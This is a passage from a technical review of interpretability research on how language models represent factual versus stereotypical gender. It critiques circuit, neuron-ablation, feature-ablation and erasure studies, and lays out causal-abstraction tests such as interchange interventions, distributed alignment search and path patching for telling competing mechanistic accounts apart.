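| Prompts tested | Circuit from gender words | Circuit from names | Circuit from nouns | Circuit from stereotypes |
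|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender words ("woman") | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Names ("Mary") | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Nouns ("sister") | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Stereotypes ("nurse") | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The stereotype circuit recovers 87 to 97% of the behaviour on factual prompts, about as much as the factual circuits themselves. The factual circuits recover 55 to 75% of the behaviour on stereotypical prompts. The gap is smaller in Olmo-7B, where the stereotype circuit recovers 98 to 100% on factual prompts and the factual circuits recover 84 to 91% on stereotypical prompts. Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are "severely entangled".

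The choice of corrupted prompts probably explains some of this. Veloso and Schütze replaced each stereotypical subject, such as "nurse", with a word of the opposite factual gender, such as "man". The resulting circuit includes any edge that differs between the two prompts, even one that carries only the factual gender of "man", so it would do well on factual prompts even in a model that kept stereotypes separate from factual gender. The factual circuits come from pairs such as "woman" and "man", which contain no stereotypical word, and they transfer less well. Replacing "nurse" with "engineer" would make the comparison fairer.

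The case of complete recovery came from the tasks where the model states a gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for stereotypical subjects scored 1.00 on prompts whose subject is a pronoun, compared with 0.80 on its own task. Yet its edge overlap with the circuit for pronoun subjects is just 0.08 (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either).

A difference in size could reconcile these figures. Suppose one circuit has 10,000 edges and sits entirely inside another with 125,000. Their overlap is 10,000/125,000, or 0.08, even though the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one. But a larger circuit also has a better chance of recovering performance on any task. All eight tasks concern gender, so the comparison has no baseline from a circuit of the same size for an unrelated task. That baseline matters because Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small also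 uses its subject-verb agreement heads for pronouns.

The type of answer mattered more than the source of the gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for pronoun answers recovered 85% of the behaviour on pronoun tasks but only 46% on tasks that ask for a gender (averages of Veloso and Schütze's published values). Much of what any two pronoun circuits share may therefore be the components that produce a pronoun.

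### Removing the neurons that matter for stereotypes

Veloso and Schütze also scored individual MLP neurons, multiplying each neuron's activation by the average gradient of the expected answer's probability as that activation rises from zero to its normal value. They ranked the neurons using prompts for the gender of a stereotypical subject, since someone trying to remove bias would start with those prompts. Then they set the top 10 or 50 neurons to zero and measured how the model divided probability among the expected answer, the opposite one and a neutral one ("they" or "person").

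| Llama-3.1-8B | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical prompts, intact model | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotypical prompts, 50 neurons removed | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual prompts, intact model | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual prompts, 50 neurons removed | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The model also got worse at factual gender, and its first choice was no longer the expected answer on about a tenth of the factual prompts. On stereotypical prompts alone, this looks like successful debiasing. StereoSet, a common bias benchmark, would not have detected this damage because it has no factual comparison.

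On stereotypical prompts, the balance between the two genders changed less than the first column suggests. The expected answer went from 2.3 times as likely as the opposite one to 2.0 times as likely, and most of the apparent debiasing came from a change in the probability of the neutral answer. On factual prompts, the ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5. The natural logarithm of the ratio fell by about 0.17 on stereotypical prompts and 0.68 on factual ones, so by this measure removing "stereotype neurons" weakened factual gender about four times as much as stereotypical gender. Ratios of average percentages are only a rough guide to individual prompts.

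The rise in neutral answers also depended on the type of ablation. When Veloso and Schütze set the same 50 neurons to their average values instead of zero, the neutral share on stereotypical prompts rose only to 7.3%. In Olmo-7B, using average values lowered the expected share far more on factual prompts (from 90.1% to 57.5%) than on stereotypical ones (from 63.7% to 49.8%).

Two control experiments on Llama-3.1-8B strengthen the case for a shared mechanism. Removing 50 random neurons changed no share by more than 0.02 percentage points, so the damage depends on which neurons are removed. Veloso and Schütze also removed 50 neurons that ranked highly only for stereotypes, and the expected shares moved by only 0.3 percentage points on both kinds of prompt. The neurons with a large effect on stereotypes therefore also ranked highly for factual gender.

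A neuron that is important on both factual and stereotypical pronoun tasks doesn't have to represent gender. One in layer 28 of Olmo-7B raises "they", "he" and "she" together. One in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B separates "his" and "himself" from "he", which is a difference in grammatical form. Others do separate the genders, such as one in layer 29 of Olmo-7B that separates "her" and "she" from "he" and "his".

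Another test on Olmo-7B gave similar evidence. When Veloso and Schütze removed the top five neurons, the model became less likely to produce any pronoun at all. Across a set of stereotypical prompts, the number of personal pronouns among the ten most likely next words fell from 308 to 130, while the number of verbs rose from 232 to 344.

All the shared neurons that Veloso and Schütze list are in layers 23 to 31 of these 32-layer models. By that point, the computations for factual and stereotypical gender may already have converged, since both lead to the same two pronouns. The list doesn't rule out earlier sharing, because Veloso and Schütze chose neurons whose output vectors translate directly into gendered words, and such neurons are usually easier to find in late layers.

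### Why one connection can carry two values

An edge carries a whole vector, so it can transmit several values at once. Take a toy network that stores factual gender in the first entry of the residual stream and stereotypical gender in the second. "Woman" is (2, 0), "nurse" is (0, 2) and "man" is (−2, 0). A head attends to the word with a weight of 0.6 and adds 1.5 to the logit difference for each unit of either entry. Its contributions are

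$$\text{woman: } 0.6 \times (2 + 0) \times 1.5 = 1.8$$

$$\text{nurse: } 0.6 \times (0 + 2) \times 1.5 = 1.8$$

$$\text{man: } 0.6 \times (-2 + 0) \times 1.5 = -1.8$$

Patching the head from the "man" sentence lowers the logit difference by 3.6 in both other sentences. A circuit search would therefore give the head the same score on the factual and the stereotypical task, and the two circuits would be identical. But erasing the second entry reduces the contribution of "nurse" to zero and leaves that of "woman" at 1.8.

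A second network could have only one gender entry, equal to 2 for both "woman" and "nurse" and −2 for "man". Every patching result would be the same as in the first network, but erasing the entry would affect both words. Edge overlap and cross-task faithfulness therefore can't distinguish the two networks. Low overlap would also be inconclusive, because a network can send copies of one value along different edges.

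Ablating single neurons is a finer test, but a neuron whose input is the sum of the two entries would also respond equally to "woman" and "nurse", so removing it would damage both predictions in either network. An experimenter has to alter particular directions within the vector to tell the two networks apart.

### Removing features instead of neurons

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) came closer to that test and concluded that stereotypes and the recognition of gender are "mechanistically independent". They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. In the toy network, a good autoencoder would separate factual and stereotypical gender into two features, even though one head carries both.

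Shan and Mueller gave an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B eight words at a time and asked it to label each "Male" or "Female". The factual task used 400 first names, and the stereotypical task used 41 occupations from WinoBias. They estimated how much each feature affected the labels for names, then set the top 100 features in each layer to zero. Accuracy on names rose from 87.3% to 88.0%, while bias on occupations fell 6.1%, from 0.686 to 0.644.

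They measured bias as the KL divergence between the model's labels for an occupation and an even split, averaged over occupations:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{1/2}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of the time that the occupation gets label *c*. An occupation that always gets the same label scores the maximum, ln 2, or 0.693. The starting value of 0.686 therefore means that, for almost every occupation, the model gave the same label every time, and 0.644 is still 93% of the maximum.

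Three occupations account for nearly all of the reduction. An average fall of 0.042 over 41 occupations is a total of about 1.72, and the scores for "cook", "CEO" and "supervisor" fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54, a total of 1.67. Each occupation appeared eight times in the test, so the average reduction depends on changes among about 24 answers. This is weak evidence that the intervention removed stereotypes in general.

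It's also unclear what the removed features represent. Shan and Mueller chose them for their estimated effect on the labels for names, yet the model labelled names just as well without them. The features they describe as examples respond to dates and numbers, technical prose and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a cue for competence and links competence to gender. Some of these features may instead help the model write a formatted list. Across their tasks, ablating features chosen by estimated effect raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, by an average of 30%.

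The result also depended on the format. When the model had to write the label before the word, ablating such features reduced gender bias but also lowered accuracy on names. Removing a feature that represented only stereotypes should not lower accuracy on names in either format.

Shan and Mueller's stronger evidence comes from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the correct answer goes against the occupation's stereotype. Ablating features found on the occupation task made the model rely less on stereotypes without making it worse at resolving pronouns. Accuracy on the 240 sentences rose from 69.6% to 79.6%. Overall accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.4%, which implies that accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 82 to 83%.

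However, all four sets of features that Shan and Mueller compared produced similar gains, including a set chosen only because its features were active for a particular gender. The sentences also don't test whether the model still links "woman" to "she", so they don't show whether factual gender survived.

### Erasing stereotypes while protecting factual gender

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) tried to separate stereotypical from factual gender signals in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*. They used probes to identify the parts of a model's representations that encode each signal, then filtered out the stereotypical part. The later dual debiasing method of Limisiewicz and colleagues changes the model's weights instead, and directly measures how much the signals overlap.

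The method builds on LEACE, a linear erasure technique that changes the vectors as little as possible. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing stereotypes this way leaves the correlation with factual gender unchanged if the two signals lie in perpendicular sets of directions and are independent of each other once we know the activation vector. If the two signals were identical, erasing one would erase the other completely.

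Real models probably don't meet these conditions, so the method compares the two signals in each direction. It identifies stereotypes from occupations and factual gender from 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". It keeps a direction only if the link with stereotypes is weak enough compared with the link with factual gender, and erases the rest. In Llama 2 13B, this left 12 to 22 of the relevant directions intact in each of the 12 edited layers. The edit erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes and 54 to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

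These figures fall between the two extremes, which suggests that the signals overlap substantially but are not identical. But the loss of factual gender information depends on the threshold. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose a strict one to prioritize removing bias, so the method also erased directions with strong factual information and only a modest link to stereotypes. A looser threshold would preserve more factual gender information, but also more of the stereotype.

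They then checked the effect on predictions with a linear model:

$$p(\text{he}) - p(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_f$ are human ratings of a word's stereotypical and factual gender. The coefficients $a_s$ and $a_f$ measure how strongly each affects the model's choice of pronoun. The comparison below includes an edit that uses LEACE without protecting any factual directions.

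| | Stereotypical effect ($a_s$) | Factual effect ($a_f$) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, original | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Stereotypes erased, no protection | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| Stereotypes erased, factual gender protected | 0.119 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Stereotypes erased, no protection | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Stereotypes erased, factual gender protected | 0.140 | 0.209 |

Protection made the edit modestly more selective in Llama 2 13B, where the share of the factual effect that remained rose from 49% to 64% and the share of the stereotypical effect rose from 40% to 49%. In Llama 3 8B, protection mostly weakened the whole edit. The factual share rose from 47% to 63%, but the stereotypical share rose more, from 32% to 53%. We'd expect this if the protected directions carry both signals.

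About half of the stereotypical effect remained in both models, even though the edit erased nearly all the measured covariance in the edited layers of Llama 2 13B. Erasing covariance within a layer doesn't remove a whole mechanism, because the model can still get stereotypical information from unedited layers.

The distinction matters when translating into languages with grammatical gender. German marks gender on words such as "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" (a male and a female doctor), so a translator must track the gender a sentence states. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R 13B, a translation model based on Llama 2, and compared how accurately it translated male and female occupations into German. The gap in accuracy was 3.7 points before editing, 10.0 after the unprotected edit and 3.3 after the protected one. The protected edit was much less successful in Czech, where the gap rose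 from 2.1 points to 14.6, compared with 17.7 without protection.

### Do the findings conflict?

The studies altered different parts of different models and tested factual gender with different words:

| | What the researchers altered | Factual words | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veloso and Schütze | edges and MLP neurons | pronouns, gender words, names and nouns | Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-7B |
| Shan and Mueller | features in the residual stream | first names | Gemma-2-9B |
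| Limisiewicz and colleagues | directions in MLP layers | nouns such as "king" and "queen" | Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3 8B |

Much of the disagreement could come from which parts of the model the studies altered. If two values share a neuron, removing it erases both, so they look entangled even if removing one direction would erase only one of them. Veloso and Schütze's results show that removing whole neurons is a poor way to debias these models, but they are compatible with separate directions for stereotypes and factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues worked with directions and still lost a good deal of factual gender, so the directions seem to overlap somewhat too.

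The choice of factual words also matters. Shan and Mueller tested only names, but a model could lose part of the link between "woman" and "she" while still recognising "Mary" as female. Veloso and Schütze's circuits suggest such differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found using names recovered 96% of the behaviour on names but 83% on nouns such as "sister".

*Is She Even Relevant?* used sentences in which the stated gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), and measured where the Dutch BERT model placed "loodgieter" along its gender direction. If the model kept a single gender value at the occupation and updated it from context, "zij" should have moved that value to the female side. It often didn't, and words that can refer to either gender tended to stay on the male side. The model may store the stated gender at "zij" or in another direction,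 which would favour separate values, or it may fail to combine the pronoun with the occupation. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it measured positions without intervening on them.

The models themselves may also differ. Trinley and colleagues found stated pronouns and stereotypes much more clearly separated in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama-3.1-8B. This matches the results of Shan and Mueller, who reported independence in the first base model, and Veloso and Schütze, who reported entanglement in the second. The match could be a coincidence, because the three studies used different tasks, but it makes a single answer for all models less likely.

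## Writing the algorithm down and testing it

The studies of entanglement disagree partly because each starts from an informal description of what the model computes. A specification makes that description exact by naming the variables, giving an equation for each and assigning each to a place in the network, so it predicts a number for every experiment. Several specifications fit the nurse sentence equally well, and the usual patching experiments can't distinguish between them.

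### Three specifications

Let $d$ be the logit difference, and suppose all of it comes from the gendered words in the sentence. The values below are in the same units as $d$.

Specification A has a single gender value. Early layers write a value $G(w)$ at every gendered word $w$, whether the gender comes from a definition or a stereotype. Attention heads add up these values and copy the total, $h$, to the last position, where the output reads it:

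$$h = \sum_w G(w), \qquad d = h$$

To match the measured predictions, $G(\text{nurse})$ must be +1.98 and $G(\text{man})$ must be −2.57. This is the three-step account with numbers attached.

Specification B keeps factual gender, $f$, apart from stereotypical gender, $s$. The heads carry both, and the factual value overrides the stereotypical one:

$$f = \sum_w F(w), \quad s = \sum_w S(w), \qquad d = \begin{cases} f & \text{if } f \neq 0 \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

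Here $F(\text{man})$ is −2.57 and $S(\text{nurse})$ is +1.98, while $S(\text{man})$ and $F(\text{nurse})$ are zero.

Specification C has no gender value at all. The heads carry the identity of the noun, $p$, and late MLP layers look up its pronoun in a table $T$:

$$h = p, \qquad d = T(p)$$

with $T(\text{nurse})$ = +1.98 and $T(\text{man})$ = −2.57. In C, "she" is one more fact that the late layers store about nurses, much like "hospital".

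Each specification has at least one adjustable number per word, so all of them can match any set of ordinary sentences with one gendered word each. More sentences like "The nurse said that" would never distinguish between them.

The standard patch doesn't separate A, B and C either. Suppose we run the nurse sentence but replace the outputs of all the relevant heads with their outputs on "The man said that". In A, the heads carry −2.57. In B, they carry a factual value of −2.57 and no stereotype. In C, they carry the word "man", which the late layers look up. All three predict a logit difference of −2.57. Most of the searches in GPT-2 used this kind of patch, and the Gender Bias task that Zhang and colleagues used in November 2026 still relies on it.

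### Interventions that separate them

To tell the specifications apart, we have to change less than a head's whole output. Suppose we compare many pairs of professions and find a part of the vector at the noun that changes the pronoun when we swap it. We will call swapping only that part a narrow swap. It would replace the single gender value in A and the stereotypical gender value in B. C has no such value to replace, so a swap that leaves the profession intact should not change the pronoun.

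The table gives each specification's prediction for $d$. The value of −1.50 for "engineer" is invented, and "male" is assumed to have the same value as "man".

| Experiment | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that", all head outputs from "man" | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| "The nurse said that", narrow swap from "engineer" | −1.50 | −1.50 | +1.98 |
| "The male nurse said that", no swap | −0.59 | −2.57 | +1.98 |
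| "The male nurse said that", narrow swap from "engineer" | −4.07 | −2.57 | +1.98 |
| "The nurse said that", narrow swap from "man" | −2.57 | 0 | +1.98 |
| "The man said that", narrow swap from "nurse" | +1.98 | −2.57 | −2.57 |

The swap between "nurse" and "engineer" separates C from the other two only if we check that the profession stays the same. If the model now favours "he" and writes about bridges instead of patients, the swap has moved the word's identity, and C can explain the result. We also need to swap the entire vector as a comparison, which should change both the pronoun and the profession. If the model still writes about patients after that, it is getting the profession from somewhere else, and an unchanged profession after a narrow swap is not evidence against C.

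*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) gives an example of such a check on clinical text. OLMo-7B-Instruct wrote short descriptions of patients with multiple sclerosis. Patching a "male" activation into layer 18 at the word "sclerosis" changed the patient from Ms. Sarah Johnson to a man and left the rest of the description largely unchanged. However, the patch only worked when the researchers multiplied the activation by two or more. A specification predicts the effect of swapping in an activation at its original strength, so a swap that works only when amplified would count against the specification.

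In "the male nurse", the two kinds of gender conflict, so the model's choice of pronoun tests C even without patching. If the model prefers "he", the simplest version of C is wrong, because a lookup on "nurse" alone would give "she". C could still be right if early layers combined the two words into a single entry for "male nurse", but it would then need a table of phrases as well as professions.

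The prediction for A also depends on whether "male" and "nurse" keep separate values. The table assumes that they do and that the heads add these values later. If an early head had already merged them into one value at "nurse", the narrow swap from "engineer" would replace the total and give −1.50 instead of −4.07. A specification has to settle this before the experiment, because otherwise either result would be consistent with A.

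Swaps between factual and stereotypical words best distinguish A from B. If we learn the narrow swap from professions alone and then use it to move the value of "nurse" into "The man said that", A predicts a full reversal to +1.98. B predicts no change, because the sentence keeps its factual value, which overrides the stereotype.

C is the hardest to rule out completely. If the late layers look up the pronoun by responding mostly to one direction of the noun's vector, that direction is effectively a gender value, and C becomes a version of A. The two differ clearly only if the lookup depends on the particular profession, in which case a swap learned from one set of professions should fail on new ones.

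### Causal abstraction and its score

These tests are based on causal abstraction, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines as follows. Given an assignment of an algorithm's variables to places in a network, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two agree for every input and every intervention on those places. This is a much stronger requirement than matching the network's outputs, because it also covers the network's behaviour in states that no ordinary sentence produces.

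Nobody can try every intervention, so researchers sample them. Each test uses a base sentence and a source sentence:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of one variable. Run it on the base with that value put in, and note the answer.
2. Run the network on the source and save the activation at the place assigned to the variable. Run it on the base with that activation put in, and note the answer.
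3. Compare the two answers.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tests in which they agree. If $\mathcal{A}(b_i, s_i)$ is the algorithm's answer for the *i*th base and source and $\mathcal{N}(b_i, s_i)$ is the network's, then over *n* tests

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{N}(b_i, s_i) = \mathcal{A}(b_i, s_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and a lower one means that it does so approximately, to that degree.

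A network can answer every input correctly without following the proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes two true-or-false inputs and gets all four combinations right. The proposed algorithm had two internal variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs to test. The network's output differed from the algorithm's in six of the 32 tests, so its IIA was 81.25%.

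A high IIA can also come from easy tests. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if the base and the source are always the same sentence, IIA is just ordinary accuracy. If both professions are stereotypically female in half of the tests, a swap that does nothing will still be right in that half. The informative score is the one for tests in which the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the pronoun.

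For the choice between "she" and "he", IIA is also an all-or-nothing measure, like Prakash and Lee's reversal counts. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark for methods that look for causal variables, used a graded measure instead. With "she" as the answer for the base and "he" for the source, it is

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}\cdot\frac{p^{*}(\text{he})}{p^{*}(\text{she})}\right) = d_{\text{base}} - d_{\text{patched}}$$

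where the asterisk marks probabilities after the swap. This is simply the change in the logit difference.

A larger change is not always a better match, however, because a specification predicts a particular value. One way to score the match is to compare the size of the errors with the errors from doing nothing:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |d_i^{\text{patched}} - d_i^{\text{predicted}}|}{\sum_i |d_i^{\text{base}} - d_i^{\text{predicted}}|}$$

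Suppose the narrow swap from "engineer" moves the nurse sentence from +1.98 to +0.10, but A predicts −1.50. The error is 1.60, compared with 3.48 with no swap, so the match is 0.54. This swap would count as a failure under IIA. A swap that overshot to −4.98 would have a match of zero but would count as a success under IIA.

Neither score shows where the lost probability went. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares how much probability the source's answer gains with how much the base's answer loses. If "she" lost 20 percentage points and "he" gained only two, the intervention would mostly have damaged the model's prediction or shifted it to some other word.

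### Distributed alignment search

A narrow swap requires knowing which part of the vector holds the variable. Since a gender value is unlikely to occupy a single entry, distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction. If $b$ and $s$ are the activations from the base and the source and $a$ is a direction of length 1, DAS replaces $b$ with

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\, a$$

This gives the base the source's value along $a$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $a$ unchanged. In the earlier two-entry example, with $a$ = (0, 1), swapping in the value from "man" changes "nurse" from (3, 2) to (3, −2), which reverses the head's contribution and keeps the first entry the same.

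DAS finds $a$ by gradient descent. It freezes the model, starts from a random direction, and adjusts that direction until swaps along it make the model give the answer the algorithm predicts. Unlike a probe, DAS selects a direction for its effect on the model's output. It can also learn several directions together when a variable needs more than one. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method with Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions to use.

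Because DAS trains on the model's output, it can find a direction that works on the training pairs for reasons unrelated to the proposed variable. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated their search with meaningless answers, "dog" for one class of sentence and "give" for the other. "Dog" is not a sensible continuation of "John walked because", so any success on this control measures how well the search can fit arbitrary answers. They subtracted this success from the original effect and called the difference selectivity.

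### Path patching and a worked example

*Interpretability in the Wild* remains a good example of a tested specification. It studies how GPT-2 small picks the name that has appeared only once, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 examples, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

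*Interpretability in the Wild* proposes an algorithm with three steps: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. It assigns each step to a group of attention heads:

- Duplicate token heads read from the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition.
- S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
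- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction.

With some helpers and backups, the circuit has 26 heads.

The researchers found these roles by path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They worked backwards, first patching the direct route from each head to the logits to find the heads with a large direct effect. They then patched the routes leading into those heads, treating routes that affect where a head attends separately from routes that affect what it copies. In the nurse sentence, the same method could distinguish between a direct route from "nurse" to "that" and one that passes through "said".

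They also tested what information the early heads carry, a question similar to whether a model uses A or C. The heads might signal which name occurs twice, or only where it first occurred. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using sentences with different names in the same positions reduced it by less than 8% as much. So these heads carry a position and very little about the name itself. Only ranking heads by importance would have given the same list in either case.

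The paper then tests the circuit as a whole against three criteria, starting with faithfulness. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when everything outside it was set to its average value on sentences with three unrelated names. A simpler circuit without the backup heads did about as well, so faithfulness alone couldn't have shown that anything was missing from it.

Completeness is a stricter requirement. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. It did when the researchers removed heads at random or in whole groups. But the circuit isn't complete, because when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found one for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

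Minimality requires every head to contribute, even if only when certain other heads are removed. Every head passed, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

The specification could also be tested on new sentences. If the model uses repetition to rule out "John", then repeating "Mary" as well should lead to more wrong answers. When an added sentence mentioned "Mary" again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead.

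The gender circuits have less support. Veloso and Schütze, for example, chose theirs by faithfulness, and those circuits are lists of edges, with no variables whose values an experimenter could predict.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions change a variable and check that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing instead changes everything a specification treats as irrelevant and checks that the output stays the same. It replaces activations throughout the network with ones from randomly chosen sentences in which the variable has the same value.

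Under A, we could replace the head outputs in "The nurse said that" with those from any other sentence whose gender value is +1.98, whatever the profession. If "librarian" had that value, the swap should leave the logit difference unchanged. C allows far fewer replacements, because the other sentence must be about a nurse. A allows every replacement that C allows, so C will pass whenever A does. A pass is more impressive for A, because A allows more replacements that could change the logit difference. A specification that treated every detail as relevant would allow no replacements and pass automatically.

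Causal scrubbing compares the original network with an altered version of itself, not with the algorithm's output. If replacing details doesn't change the network's behaviour, those details didn't matter on the sentences tested, but the equation connecting the variable to the pronoun could still be wrong. For example, scrubbing could confirm that only a gender value reaches the last position without showing whether two such values add up or one overrides the other.

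### Interchange tests with names

CausalGym includes an interchange test for gender. It has 29 tasks, most of them about grammar, and one asks for the right pronoun after a name, as in "John walked because he" and "Jane walked because she". Arora and colleagues ran it on nine Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They learned one direction for each layer and each part of the sentence from 400 examples, then tested it on 100 others. The score takes the most effective part of the sentence in each layer and averages over layers. These are the results for the largest model:

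| What Arora and colleagues swapped | Change in logit difference | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 3.81 | 4.20 |
| Direction from DAS | 4.18 | 3.15 |
| Direction from a probe | 3.58 | 4.08 |
| Difference between the class averages | 1.37 | 1.99 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

(Selectivity can exceed the original effect because a swap sometimes moves "dog" and "give" slightly the wrong way.)

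Intervening on a single direction is enough to change the pronoun after a name, while a random direction has no effect, as A and B predict for factual gender. The direction of greatest variation has only about an eighth of the effect of the direction found by DAS, so gender directions that researchers have found by principal component analysis and never tested by intervention may also have weak effects.

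Swapping the direction DAS found had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, even though the whole vector contains all the gender information at that position. If that direction were the model's gender value, we'd expect the two swaps to have about the same effect. Either the rest of the vector partly counteracts gender, or DAS has found a direction that changes the model's output more than ordinary names do. After correcting for the control task, the probe's direction does better than the DAS direction.

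The test has two further limits as evidence about the nurse sentence. Arora and colleagues kept the test sentences out of the training set but built both sets from the same templates and word lists, so a direction that only worked for those names could still score well. The task also includes no professions, so it doesn't show whether "nurse" changes the pronoun through the same direction as "Jane".

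### Interchange tests with stereotypes

In June 2026, Trinley and colleagues published the closest test so far, using their passages about a technician and a customer with different pronouns. They proposed three algorithms for choosing the technician's next pronoun: repeating the one stated for the technician, repeating the most recent one, and following the stereotype for the occupation. They used Boundless DAS to look for a set of directions corresponding to each algorithm.

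On the passages designed to isolate stereotypes, swapping the stereotype directions produced the stereotypical pronoun 95% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 89% in OLMo-2-13B, but only 60% in Gemma-2-9B, 58% in Llama-3.1-8B and 38% in OLMo-2-1B. Guessing among the three pronouns would be right about a third of the time. So some models seem to have a variable of this kind, but the evidence for it in others is weak.

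These results don't decide between A, B and C, because the experiment never replaces one profession's stereotype with another's. In the examples that Trinley and colleagues give, the base and the source are both about a technician, so the stereotype is the same in both. In some of the successful cases, the model might also have chosen "he" without any swap. The paper also doesn't test whether the model still treats the person as a technician after the swap.

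The experiment does give indirect evidence on whether stated and stereotypical gender share a variable. Trinley and colleagues tested the directions they learned for each algorithm on the stereotype passages. In OLMo-2-13B, the directions for the stated pronoun scored 80% and those for stereotypes 82%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 65% and 60%. We would expect both pairs of scores under A. In Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 44% and 70%, which is closer to what we would expect under B. The evidence is indirect because a pronoun stated earlier in the passage isn't the same as a noun like "man".

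They then combined the three algorithms in one equation. Each algorithm votes for a pronoun, and the votes add to that pronoun's score:

$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}[a = g] + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}[a = r] + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}[a = s]$$

Here *g*, *r* and *s* are the stated, most recent and stereotypical pronouns, and the weights come from fitting the equation to each model. The predicted and actual probabilities had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 across the ten models, where 1 is a perfect match. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the three pronouns together explain almost all of the behaviour.

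The measure gives high scores too easily to support that. The stereotype term alone scores between 0.870 and 0.991, and in Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the stated pronoun slightly raises the similarity, from 0.970 to 0.974. However, removing the stereotype term lowers the similarity in all ten models, even though every passage states a pronoun. If stated gender strictly overrode stereotypes, as in B, removing that term should have had no effect. The drops are mostly small, but they suggest that B needs a weighted sum instead of an override.

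*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) offers a more general approach, combining several algorithms when no single one fits the network. For gender bias, however, a mixture of A, B and C could fit nearly any result unless researchers specify beforehand the conditions under which each applies.

### Conflicting cues in translation

In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (November 2026) tested how models handle conflicting gender cues. They had models translate sentences about, for example, a cook and a housekeeper, in which only a later "he" or "she" reveals the housekeeper's gender. Italian, Spanish, French and German usually mark gender on the noun or its article, so the translation shows which cue the model followed. They used 1,582 pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun and counted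 a pair as correct if both translations had the right gender.

Two general-purpose models got 10 to 24% of pairs right. TowerPlus, a model trained for translation, got 64 to 87%, depending on the language. Yet it also had the strongest masculine default, choosing masculine forms about 90% of the time when the pronoun was "they". If a model added the default and the pronoun's effect into one score, a stronger default should make it follow "she" less often, unless the pronoun's effect were also stronger. A pronoun that overrides the default would explain both results more simply, though this comparison covers only a handful of models that differ in other ways.

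Manna and colleagues then ranked attention heads by how much they attend to the pronoun while the model writes the profession, and zeroed as many as 20 of the top heads. On pairs the models had translated correctly, this disrupted feminine forms and left masculine ones mostly unaffected. They suggest that the heads correct a masculine default when the sentence requires a feminine form. None of the three specifications contains such a default, so each would need an extra term for translation.

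These heads might transmit a gender value, the pronoun itself, or a signal that the default doesn't apply. Ablation can't tell these possibilities apart, because setting the heads to zero would remove any of the three. Patching the heads from a "he" sentence into a "she" sentence with a different profession would start to do so.

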